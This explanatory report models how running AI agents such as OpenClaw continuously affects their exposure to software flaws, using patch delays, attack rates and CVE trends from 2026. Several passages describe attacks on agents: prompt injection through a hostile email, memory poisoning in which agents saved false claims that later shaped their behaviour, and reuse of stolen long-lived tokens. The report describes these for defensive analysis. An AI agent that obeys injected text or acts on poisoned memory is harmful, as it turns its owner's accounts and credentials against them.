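# How running AI agents continuously changes their exposure to security flaws

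## Persistent agents, standing access and the life of a security flaw

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents stop after one task. Others run continuously, start work on a schedule or when a message arrives, and hold the passwords and access tokens for their owner's accounts. Both kinds contain security flaws, as all software does. Running an agent continuously changes its exposure to those flaws even if it does the same work, partly because of how people build and run such agents, and partly because of what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last vulnerable copy is gone.

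### Three ways of running the same agent

A persistent agent is an AI agent that runs continuously, acts without needing a request each time and keeps memory between tasks. A well-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dates the mainstream adoption of such agents to early 2026 and names seven variants with the same core design that appeared within weeks.

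OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single, continuously running "Gateway" process on each computer, which holds all the chat connections and which the operating system restarts if it stops. The language model runs only in bursts, when a message arrives or a timer runs out. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a check that runs every 30 minutes by default, without a request from the user. In each check the agent may go through a mailbox, a news feed or a code repository. If it finds nothing that needs attention, it sends no message, so the owner may never learn what it read.

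The agent keeps notes between bursts in files on disk. These files record what it has learned, who its owner is and how it should behave, and the software loads them into the model's input at the start of every session. The agent can also edit them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, reports that the program has full access to the owner's machine and connects to email and financial services.

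An agent that uses those services at any hour needs credentials that are always available. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the files on disk include logins for chat channels and the model provider, as well as OAuth tokens, which give a program access to an account without the account's password. Some are refresh tokens, which the holder can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, reports that OpenClaw kept its keys and tokens in plain text. According to more recent OpenClaw documentation, many of them are stored in local database files. The documentation recommends tight file permissions but still advises operators to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets.

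Standing access means permissions and credentials that stay valid whether or not a task needs them. An agent with standing access to a mailbox can open it even when it has no task to do, and so can anyone who has copied the agent's token.

A batch job, by contrast, does a set piece of work and then ends, like a nightly run that files the day's invoices. An interactive program runs while a person uses it, like a coding assistant that a developer opens in the morning and closes at lunch. The same model with the same instructions could run in any of these ways. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a manual page for an agent named Hermes, describes a similar choice between a scheduled job that opens a fresh, isolated session on each run and a recurring prompt that returns to one continuing conversation and everything already in it.

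Real systems don't always fit these definitions. OpenClaw, for instance, lets an operator restrict a scheduled check to certain hours, but the Gateway stays connected outside those hours, so the model may be idle while outsiders can still reach the software. Standing access and continuous running are also separate choices. A nightly batch job can read a key that never expires, and an operator could in principle give a persistent agent a new short-lived credential for every task. In practice, persistent agents tend to have standing access because they need to work when their owners aren't there to log in.

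### The life of a flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in software that lets someone break the rules about who may do what on a system. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, proposed a life cycle for such flaws that later models build on. Adapted to a program that stays on, it runs roughly like this:

1. A programmer writes the flaw into the code, and the code reaches users.
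2. Someone finds it. This may be a researcher or an attacker, and outsiders often cannot tell when it happened.
3. The finder discloses it to the developer, to the public or to both.
4. The developer releases a fix.
5. The operator installs the fix, which puts corrected files on the machine.
6. The program restarts and runs the corrected code.

A process normally keeps using the code it loaded when it started, so installing a fix and running it are different events. Arbaugh and colleagues did not separate the two, counting a computer as "hardened" once it had all its patches. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a later model from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, also has a single event for deployment. The difference hardly matters for a batch job, which loads whatever is on disk at its next run, but it may matter a good deal for a process that stays up for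 weeks.

The steps need not come in this order. According to Arbaugh and colleagues, only creation, discovery and disclosure must happen in sequence. A fix, wide publicity and ready-made attack tools can then come in any order. CERT/CC distinguishes between when a developer has a fix ready and when someone deploys it, because the gap depends on who runs the software. The maker of an online service can repair it before the public hears of the flaw. When customers run the software on their own machines, somebody usually has to learn of the fix before it can be installed. This applies to an agent on its owner's laptop unless the agent updates itself.

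Studies give very different figures for how often a fix comes before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) covers 312 timelines, and the fix came before disclosure in 86% of them and after it in 6%. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied flaws with evidence of exploitation. Where they could put the two dates in order, the first recorded fix came after disclosure in 365 cases, at the same recorded moment in 147 and before it in 13. The two studies cover different flaws and use different kinds of fix date. For most software libraries, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had only the date of a package from a distributor such as Red Hat, which can appear months after the original developers' release, so some of the apparent delay comes from the records. It seems fair to treat a public flaw with no available fix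 as an ordinary event, but not to put a percentage on it.

Attacks can begin any time after someone finds a flaw. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Attacks can also start late and continue for years. The data of Arbaugh and colleagues include phf, a small web-server program whose flaw a researcher published in February 1996. Advisories with corrections followed within weeks, and the first known attack script appeared in June. Reported break-ins rose sharply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. An attack script came much sooner for a mail-server flaw in the same data. It was public in July 1998, six days after the fix was announced. These histories rely on voluntary reports from victims, so they are better evidence of when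 attacks happened than of how many there were.

The CVE register (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly reported flaw an identifier, and each entry is called a CVE. The database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used held 418,263 CVE records on 3 November 2026. The KEV catalog (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities), maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is far shorter because it lists only flaws with evidence of exploitation. It had 1,766 entries on that date, equal to about 0.4% of the number of CVE records. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that KEV status is one of four factors in a directive CISA issued on 10 June, which tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first (CISA, 2026).

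Absence from the KEV catalog is weak evidence of safety, though. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy drew on several catalogs and other sources and found evidence that 3,758 flaws had been exploited, more than twice CISA's number. A listing date also doesn't show when attacks began. CISA listed 287 flaws on the catalog's first day in November 2021, and attacks on flaws in bulk listings like this had often begun years earlier.

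A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. Some writers use the term more widely. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* applies it to any flaw without a public fix, and traces the name to the number of days the vendor has known about the problem. An n-day is a flaw that attackers use after its fix is published. A zero-day can become an n-day, since attacks that start before the fix may continue against machines that have not installed it. Quick patching gives no protection against a zero-day until the fix appears, but keeping the software out of attackers' reach, or giving it less access, might. Once the fix is published, the operator's exposure also depends on how long they take to install it.

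### What continuous running may change

Running an agent continuously may change how long attackers can reach the software, how long an existing fix goes uninstalled, and how long an attacker keeps benefiting from a successful attack. Time in reach is only one of these factors, so the common assumption that a program running all day carries 24 times the risk of one running for an hour a day may be wrong.

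That arithmetic holds only if attacks arrive at times unrelated to the program's schedule and are not repeated. Some attacks partly fit this description. In the mail-server case, Arbaugh and colleagues describe scans across whole address ranges, some covering several million computers. A machine that was off during one scan would have escaped it, but not the next scan if it was on by then. Other attacks can still take effect later. A hostile email that arrives at 3 a.m., perhaps with text that makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions (prompt injection), stays in the mailbox until the morning's batch job or the returning user opens it, so stopping the agent overnight only delays its exposure.

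Patch delay is the number of days from the release of a fix until the running software uses it. A batch job starts afresh each time, so it doesn't keep old code in memory between runs, but it can start the same outdated copy every night for a year if nobody updates the files. A persistent process must also be restarted before it uses the fix, and operators may put this off because it interrupts work and drops connections. However, a program that is always on can check for updates at any hour, whereas an application opened once a month can check only then. Automatic restarts of the kind OpenClaw uses shorten the delay only if someone has already installed the new code. Finding out whether persistent agents run older code than other programs requires measurement.

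Fixing the flaw also does not undo a break-in. Arbaugh and colleagues classify computers as hardened, vulnerable or compromised. A patch hardens a vulnerable computer but does not remove an intruder from a compromised one. CISA's June directive therefore requires agencies that patch the most serious flaws to check whether attackers have already used them, because, as Mascellino puts it, "a fix rarely evicts an intruder". A foothold is an attacker's continuing presence on a system or in an agent's stored memory.

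Malicious code that exists only in a batch job's process ends when the job does, but in a persistent process it could keep reading new mail for weeks. A restart would remove the code from the process but might leave other traces. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes attacks on agents as a chain in which hostile text enters, turns into an action, is saved in stored state and spreads through connected services. Several tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) check directly whether attacks persist in stored state. The testers plant content in one session and restart the Gateway, which clears the conversation but leaves the files on disk. They then make a harmless request to see whether the planted content still affects the answer.

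Zhang and colleagues measured a milder version, with false claims in place of malicious instructions. They let OpenClaw agents read the claims on a mock social network during background checks. The agents saved the claims to long-term memory through routine note-taking up to 91% of the time, and the claims influenced behaviour in a later session up to 76% of the time. The tests used a version of OpenClaw released in January 2026.

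*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) points out that a thief may be able to reuse an agent's long-lived credentials outside the environment they came from. Shutting down the agent doesn't disable a copied token, which works until it expires or someone revokes it. A batch job with a permanent key has the same weakness, so this part of the damage depends more on standing access than on how long the agent runs.

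There is still little evidence on these lasting effects. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures in persistent agents can appear late, compound and be hard to reverse, which fits the experiments so far. But *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that had attacked agents and released their materials, and found that most of the work concerned prompts, memory and tools in single agents, while persistent and long-running threats had been tested less.

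## How risk adds up over time

A simple model can combine how long an agent is within attackers' reach with how long its flaws go unpatched to estimate the chance that an attacker compromises it at least once in a given period. The damage that follows a break-in has to be considered separately. The model comes from work on ordinary software, and it fits agents because the program around the language model is ordinary software too. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that such programs inherit the usual weaknesses of deployed systems, and that these weaknesses matter more in an agent because it can immediately use whatever access it has.

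### The risk from one flaw

The model counts both the patch delay, D, and the attack onset, X, in days from the release of a fix. The attack onset is the day of the first attacks on the flaw, and it is negative if they came before the fix. The exposure window, W, is the number of days on which the flaw is both under attack and unfixed:

W = max(0, D − X)

With a patch delay of 43 days and attacks starting on day 5, the window lasts 38 days. With the same delay and attacks starting 7 days before the fix is released, it lasts 50 days. If the software has the fix by day 3 and attacks start on day 5, D − X is negative, so the window is zero.

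*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) estimates the share of computers that are exploitable each day by multiplying the share still without the patch by the share of exploits (working attack methods) that already exist. With inputs from earlier measurements, the exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Adding up the daily shares gives the average exposure window in days, so a minority of computers that are patched very late can account for much of it.

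During an exposure window, an agent is broken into only if an attack reaches it. The attack rate, r, is the average number of working attacks that reach one exposed system per day during the window. A rate of 0.005, for example, means an average of one attack every 200 days. The running share, s, is the fraction of time the software is running and reachable. If the timing of attacks is unrelated to the agent's schedule, and attacks on a stopped program fail, then an average of r × s attacks succeed per day.

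Suppose r is 0.005 and the agent never stops. Its chance of getting through one day untouched is about 0.995, and its chance of getting through 50 such days is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.78. Cutting the days into ever shorter intervals turns this product into exp(−r·s·W), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance that at least one attack succeeds through this flaw is therefore

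1 − exp(−r·s·W)

which comes to 22% for the 50-day window.

The same formula appears in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the rate at which the event happens to those who have escaped it so far. Here the hazard is r·s during the exposure window and zero outside it. Unlike probabilities, hazards from independent causes can be added. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) starts from published forecasts of the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Scaling a 90% chance over 30 days up to a year would give more than 100%, so the paper converts the forecasts into daily hazards, which can be added across computers and extended over any period. This method covers flaws already found on a particular computer, but a model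 of an agent's next few years also has to allow for flaws that nobody has reported yet.

### From one flaw to several years

Let q be the chance that an exploited flaw leads to a compromise, averaged over all such flaws:

q = average of 1 − exp(−r·s·W)

The formula has to be applied to each flaw's exposure window before averaging, because averaging the windows first can overstate the risk. Suppose half of all flaws have no exposure window and the other half have one of 80 days. The average window is 40 days, and at one attack a day the formula would give a near-certain compromise for a window of that length. But q is only 50%, because half of the flaws carry no risk.

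Let λ (lambda) be the number of flaws per year that affect the agent and that attackers will exploit. This is a small subset of the flaws that people report. The model assumes that they arrive at random around a steady average, a pattern known as a Poisson process, so some years bring more than λ and others fewer. On average, λ × q of them lead to a compromise each year. The step that gave the risk from one flaw then works again, with years in place of days, and the chance of at least one compromise in T years is

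1 − exp(−λTq)

The formula counts all of a flaw's risk in the year the flaw arrives, even if its exposure window runs into the next year. For an agent that has been running for some time, exposure left over from the previous year roughly offsets exposure that continues into the next. A newly installed, fully patched agent has no exposure left over from the previous year, so its first-year risk is slightly lower than the formula gives.

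### The standard example

The example below returns throughout, always with the same inputs. All of them are assumptions, and later sections compare them with measurements.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Exploited flaws affecting the agent (λ) | 4 a year |
| Attack rate (r) | 0.005 a day |
| Running share (s) | 1 (never stops) |
| Patch delay (D) | 43 days |
| Attack onset (X) | 7 days before the fix for 30% of flaws, 5 days after it for 70% |

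Zero-days make up 30% of the flaws, and each has a 50-day window and a 22.1% chance of compromise. The others each have a 38-day window and a 17.3% chance. The weighted average chance, q, is 0.3 × 0.221 + 0.7 × 0.173, or about 0.187. Four such flaws a year give about 0.75 expected compromises, so the one-year risk of at least one compromise is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%.

The risk is lower than 75% because some years bring two or more successful attacks through different flaws and others bring none. It is 6% over one month, 78% over two years and 89% over three years. The agent does not become safer as the curve flattens. An agent that has avoided compromise for two years still has a 53% chance of being compromised in the third, because the hazard is the same as on the first day.

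The result depends heavily on the attack rate, which is probably the hardest input to measure. With everything else unchanged, the one-year risk falls to 8% at an attack rate of 0.0005 a day and rises to 97% at 0.05 a day. The 53% is therefore useful for comparing ways of running an agent, but not as a forecast for any real agent.

### When running time stops mattering

The product r·s·W is the expected number of attacks on an agent during one exposure window. When this number is well below 1, the risk is roughly proportional to it, so halving the running time nearly halves the risk. When it reaches 3, the risk is 95% and more attacks barely increase it, an effect called saturation.

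Over 40 days, at an attack rate of 0.01 a day, an agent that runs continuously faces an average of 0.4 attacks and has a 33% chance of being compromised through this flaw. Running for only an hour a day lowers that chance to 1.7%, a reduction close to the 24-fold cut in running time. At a rate of one attack a day, the continuous agent is almost certain to be compromised. The agent that runs for an hour a day is exposed for only 40 hours in total, but it still faces an average of 1.7 attacks and has an 81% chance of being compromised.

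Moderately faster patching also helps little once risk has saturated. At one attack a day, shortening the patching window from 40 days to 20 barely lowers the risk for an agent that runs continuously, and even a one-day window leaves a 63% risk. When attackers are exploiting a flaw widely, the defender has to remove nearly all of the exposure to be much safer.

These figures leave out attacks that can wait until the agent next starts, such as a hostile email. If a fifth of attacks can wait and the flaw is still there when the agent starts, the risk at 0.01 attacks a day rises from 1.7% to 8.9% for the agent that runs one hour a day. Nearly all of that risk comes from the waiting attacks, so running the agent for only ten minutes a day would hardly help.

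Exposure can also depend on the time of day an agent runs. If an attacker scans only in the afternoon, a nightly job is never exposed, while a job that runs at the hour of the scan is exposed every time. The running share may also differ between parts of the same agent. For example, OpenClaw's Gateway keeps running while the language model is idle, so a flaw in its network code has a running share near 1.

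### The zero-day floor

For a zero-day, X is negative, so even a patch delay of zero leaves a window as long as the attackers' head start.

In the standard example, each zero-day carries a 3.4% risk during its 7-day head start. The other 70% of flaws carry no risk if the fix is running by day 5, when attacks on them begin. Instant patching therefore cuts the one-year risk from 53% to 4%, the lowest that faster patching can bring it. This minimum also depends on the attack rate. At one attack a day, almost every zero-day is successfully exploited within its 7 days, so with 1.2 zero-days a year the minimum is 70%.

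Some zero-days give attackers a longer head start than assumed. Bilge and Dumitraş found an average head start of 312 days before disclosure. If a fix arrived on the day of disclosure, an attack rate of 0.005 a day would give a 79% chance of compromise per flaw. The true rate was probably much lower for most computers, because attackers who want to keep a flaw secret have reason to use it sparingly. Long head starts and high attack rates may therefore seldom occur together.

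An earlier family of models contains a similar floor. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates how long an attacker needs to break into one component of a system. An attacker with a ready-made exploit for a known flaw needs one day on average. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit needs 5.8 days per attempt to find or write one. If there is no usable flaw, the attacker waits for a new one, and the model assumes that new flaws appear about every 30 days on average. Even when a component has no known flaws, the expected time to break into it is therefore 21 days for an expert and 193 days for a novice who can use only 15% of flaws.

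McQueen and colleagues applied this model to a small industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the system's flaws but left 11 of the 19 on its weakest component, and the expected time for an expert to break into that component rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days. They note that they had not validated these times. The model usefully treats attacker skill as a separate factor, whereas the attack rate r combines it with other factors in a single number. It is less suited to agents because it measures time from when an attacker is already working on the target, and for most agents much of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will try.

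Later work extended the idea from single components to whole networks. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), Leversage and Byres built directly on McQueen's approach. Their *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides a system into zones that an attacker has to cross. The standard example has only one zone, since a single working attack compromises the agent. The example would therefore overstate the risk for an agent behind other defences.

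### Flaws that come in clusters

The yearly formula assumes that each flaw's chance of being exploited is independent of the others. Shaffer and Voicu show how large the resulting error can be, using an example of 15 flaws in the same web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation within 30 days. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26%. If attackers instead either target the framework as a whole or leave it alone, the chance is about 2%, and the independent calculation is 13 times too high. Flaws in an agent's software could well be related in this way, because many of them are in the same few components.

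Flaws also tend to arrive in bursts. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 flaws that an automated testing service run by Google found in 260 open-source projects. If flaws arrived at random at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the gaps between discoveries would follow an exponential distribution. In the stretch of data that the paper describes most closely, distributions that allow for very long gaps fitted better. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) reports bursts both in open-source data and in the security tickets of a logistics company. These are discoveries, though, and most discovered flaws are never attacked. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) examined detected infections, which are closer to a measure of attacks, and found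 that they clearly departed from a Poisson process in three of five organisations. Its proposed explanation concerns what the analysts knew, so some of the clustering may come from how infections were detected.

Suppose half of all years bring no exploited flaws and the other half bring eight on average, so the long-run average is still four. The chance of at least one compromise in a randomly chosen year is then 39% instead of 53%. The expected number of successful attacks is the same, but they all happen in the bad years.

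Bursts can also raise the risk by slowing repairs. Yun and colleagues model open flaws as a queue, in which each flaw waits until someone patches it or an attacker exploits it. Whoever does the patching has limited time, so a burst of new flaws lengthens the wait for all of them. The standard example assumes that D stays at 43 days however many flaws arrive. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that updates itself, but an owner who has to test and install every fix by hand will probably fall behind in a busy month.

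### Rates that change

The model also assumes a constant attack rate throughout the exposure window. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 entries in the KEV catalog, using the time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited, and found that the hazard falls as a flaw ages. At the steep end of the range they recommend, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of what it was on day 1.

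If attacks on an agent declined at a rate in the middle of that range, the first 5 days of a 40-day window would contain 29% of its attacks, instead of the 12.5% expected if attacks were spread evenly. Shortening a long patch delay by a few days would help less than the standard example suggests, and patching within the first few days would help more.

But the catalog records when someone first confirmed exploitation anywhere, which is closer to the attack onset X than to the rate at which attacks reach one machine. The falling curve may also come from mixing different kinds of flaws. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This could happen even if each person's risk is constant, because those at high risk reoffend early and drop out of the count, leaving people who were at low risk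 from the start. Similarly, the curve may fall because attackers exploit attractive flaws within days and unattractive ones only rarely, even if no single flaw becomes safer as it ages.

The whole process could also speed up, and defenders who only kept pace with attackers would then lose more often, because there would be more races between them. In a simplified version of their model, Yun and colleagues represented AI use by both sides by multiplying the rates of new flaws, attacks and patches by four. The typical number of open flaws did not change, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. In the standard example, with four times as many flaws, four times the attack rate, and both D and X a quarter as long, q stays at 0.19. The expected number of compromises still rises from 0.75 to 3 a year, and the one-year risk rises from 53% to 95%.

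### Fleets of agents

Differences between agents have the same effect on a fleet as differences between prisoners have on the reoffending rate. Assume that half of a fleet is exposed, with 1.4 expected compromises per agent a year, and that the other half is sheltered, with 0.1. The average is 0.75, as in the standard example, but the share of agents that attackers have compromised at least once grows more slowly:

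| Years | All agents identical | Half exposed, half sheltered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 42% |
| 2 | 78% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 62% |
| 5 | 98% | 70% |

After one year, agents from the exposed half make up only about a fifth of those that remain uncompromised, and the average hazard among the survivors has fallen from 0.75 to 0.38 a year. An operator who sees fewer new compromises might credit better defences, although nothing about any agent has changed. Each agent in the exposed half still has a 75% chance of being compromised in the first year.

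Agents that run the same software have the same flaws, so a year with many exploited flaws raises the risk for all of them at once. If identical agents have the standard inputs and attacks reach each one independently, about 34% of a large fleet is compromised in a year with two exploited flaws, and 71% in a year with six. The 53% figure is an average over years with different numbers of exploited flaws, and few of those years will be close to it.

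The number of compromised agents varies more if one attack can reach many agents at once. In the extreme case, where every attack hits the whole fleet, there is a 53% chance that all the agents are compromised during the year and a 47% chance that none are. The expected number is the same as before. Shaffer and Voicu make this point about hundreds of computers behind one vulnerable gateway, where shared exposure clusters the events without changing their expected number. This makes little difference to the owner of a single agent, but for a company that runs a thousand, or a service that all of them connect to, it may determine whether an attack causes a minor disruption or a disaster.

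OpenClaw shows how large such a group can be. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard researchers scanned the internet and found 28,663 addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels. Of the instances they identified, 12,812 were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the number of exposed deployments above 40,000 by the end of the research period. Many were concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggests that people were copying the same insecure set-up. These are counts of exposed machines, and attackers may have broken into far fewer.

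*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same language model can all fail on the same input, so a single hostile prompt could affect every one of them. Using several different agent programs would reduce the risk from shared software flaws, but would not remove this risk if they all call the same model.

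## How fast new flaws are found

The standard example assumes that each year attackers exploit four new flaws that affect the agent. This rate, λ, depends on how many undiscovered flaws the software contains, how quickly people find them, and what share of them attackers exploit. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, and the best records give only publication dates, which may come years after someone first found the flaw.

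### The surge of 2026

The number of published flaws rose steeply in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

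The exact date depends on who is counting. VulnCheck, a security company, had 100,222 entries that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, as Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, notes. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts records directly from the CVE register. Its figure is lower than Google's for January and higher for August, but it shows the same trend:

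| Month | All CVEs | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4,249 | 1,804 (42%) |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 (48%) |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 (58%) |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 (46%) |

The growth includes serious flaws, with the number rated high or critical nearly quadrupling between January and November. These severity ratings are based on how much harm a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit, not on whether anyone will exploit it.

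Forecasters underestimated the rise. Help Net Security's June article *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* gave a full-year forecast, which Epoch AI's running total passed in September. The monthly count then grew only 1% from October to November. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. But one flat month is weak evidence of a peak, because, as Help Net Security points out, counts often dip when the people who process reports are ill or on holiday.

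### How much of the rise comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searches, according to Cornelißen. His claim is hard to verify. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combines two lists of flaws credited to AI tools, for a total of 1,061. That is about 3% of the CVEs that Epoch AI counted in the first half of the year. The true share is probably much higher. Markovic reports that CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and that cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number.

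No single AI company accounts for much of the rise. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself, under Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many of the company's reports don't become CVEs. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

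Some of the growth has little to do with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished records, more security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growing amount of software in the world. A few suppliers can also affect the total. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) names the router company Totolink and the software company Oracle among those behind many of the year's disclosures. The Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) points out that the team knows some of these bugs are not real vulnerabilities.

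AI tools seem to find a different mix of flaws. Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they identified as probably AI-discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. They rated a smaller share of the AI-discovered flaws as low risk (39%, compared with 69% of the rest) and a larger share as medium risk (58%, compared with 28%), which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. The researchers think the different mix is largely because people often point the tools at infrastructure and at the boundaries between levels of privilege. Remote code execution is particularly serious when an agent keeps its credentials on the machine it runs on.

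### Why more flaws need not mean more risk

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published flaws, including those that AI finds. Of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in Garrity's study, VulnCheck had confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. This is close to the 1.4% it reports for all flaws, so the study shows no sign that attackers prefer flaws found by AI. But with only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

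Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited. Weeks later, on 25 November, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attackers were also using a critical flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites. These numbers will keep changing, because attacks can start late and most of the year's flaws are only a few months old.

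Google's estimate of the exploited share is much lower than VulnCheck's, at 0.23%, or one in 431. Part of the gap comes from the method. VulnCheck divides all flaws newly confirmed as exploited, including some published years earlier, by the number of CVEs published in the same period, while Google's figure covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. The two organisations also see different attacks, and VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is much longer.

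VulnCheck's data suggest that λ has grown much more slowly than the number of disclosed CVEs. CVEs increased by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while newly exploited flaws increased by 10%. An owner who raised their risk estimate in proportion to CVEs would therefore have overstated the change, unless attackers just haven't exploited the new flaws yet.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

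Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether software contains few enough flaws that finding and fixing them eventually makes it safer. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, looked for a decline in the rate at which people found flaws in programs as those programs aged. The data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods. Rescorla argued that if the number of remaining flaws barely falls, publishing flaws may do more harm than good, because it tells attackers about flaws they might never have found.

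*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reports a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. The study covered 15 versions over 7.5 years. It counted flaws in the original code separately from flaws introduced by later changes, because a combined count can hide an improvement in the original code. Reports of flaws in the original code fell, but slowly. Those flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years and made up 62% of all flaws reported during the study.

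Even if fewer flaws remain to be found, defenders benefit less when they and attackers find different ones. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. The flaws they used stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after their first discovery, and outsiders found and published only about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw that a defender finds and fixes is seldom one that a particular attacker already holds.

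*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) measured the time from when a programmer writes a flaw to when someone fixes it. The average across large open-source projects was about four years, with project averages ranging from roughly two years for the Chromium browser to seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if each flaw had the same chance of discovery every year.

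That pattern allows a rough calculation of what better search tools would do. If programmers add flaws at a steady rate, each flaw survives for four years on average, and developers fix every flaw that is found, then in the long run people find flaws as fast as programmers create them. A tool that made every flaw four times as easy to find would quadruple discoveries at first. As the number of remaining flaws shrank, discoveries would fall to 2.1 times the old rate after one year and 1.15 times after three. They would eventually return to the old rate, with a quarter as many flaws left in the code.

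The 2026 surge could be the start of such a cycle. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes roughly this view. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, version 150 of the browser fixed 271 flaws that the Mythos model had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects "are finite" and that cheap discovery erodes the advantage of attackers, who can spend months looking for a single flaw. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw.

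But the 271 fixes show only that the stock of flaws was large, not how many remain. A later fall in discoveries wouldn't show that either, because the tools may have found the easy flaws and missed harder ones that the next generation of models could find. The assumption that new flaws appear at a steady rate is also weak. If people write more software because AI makes it cheaper, more flaws will appear, and the long-run rate of discovery will rise too.

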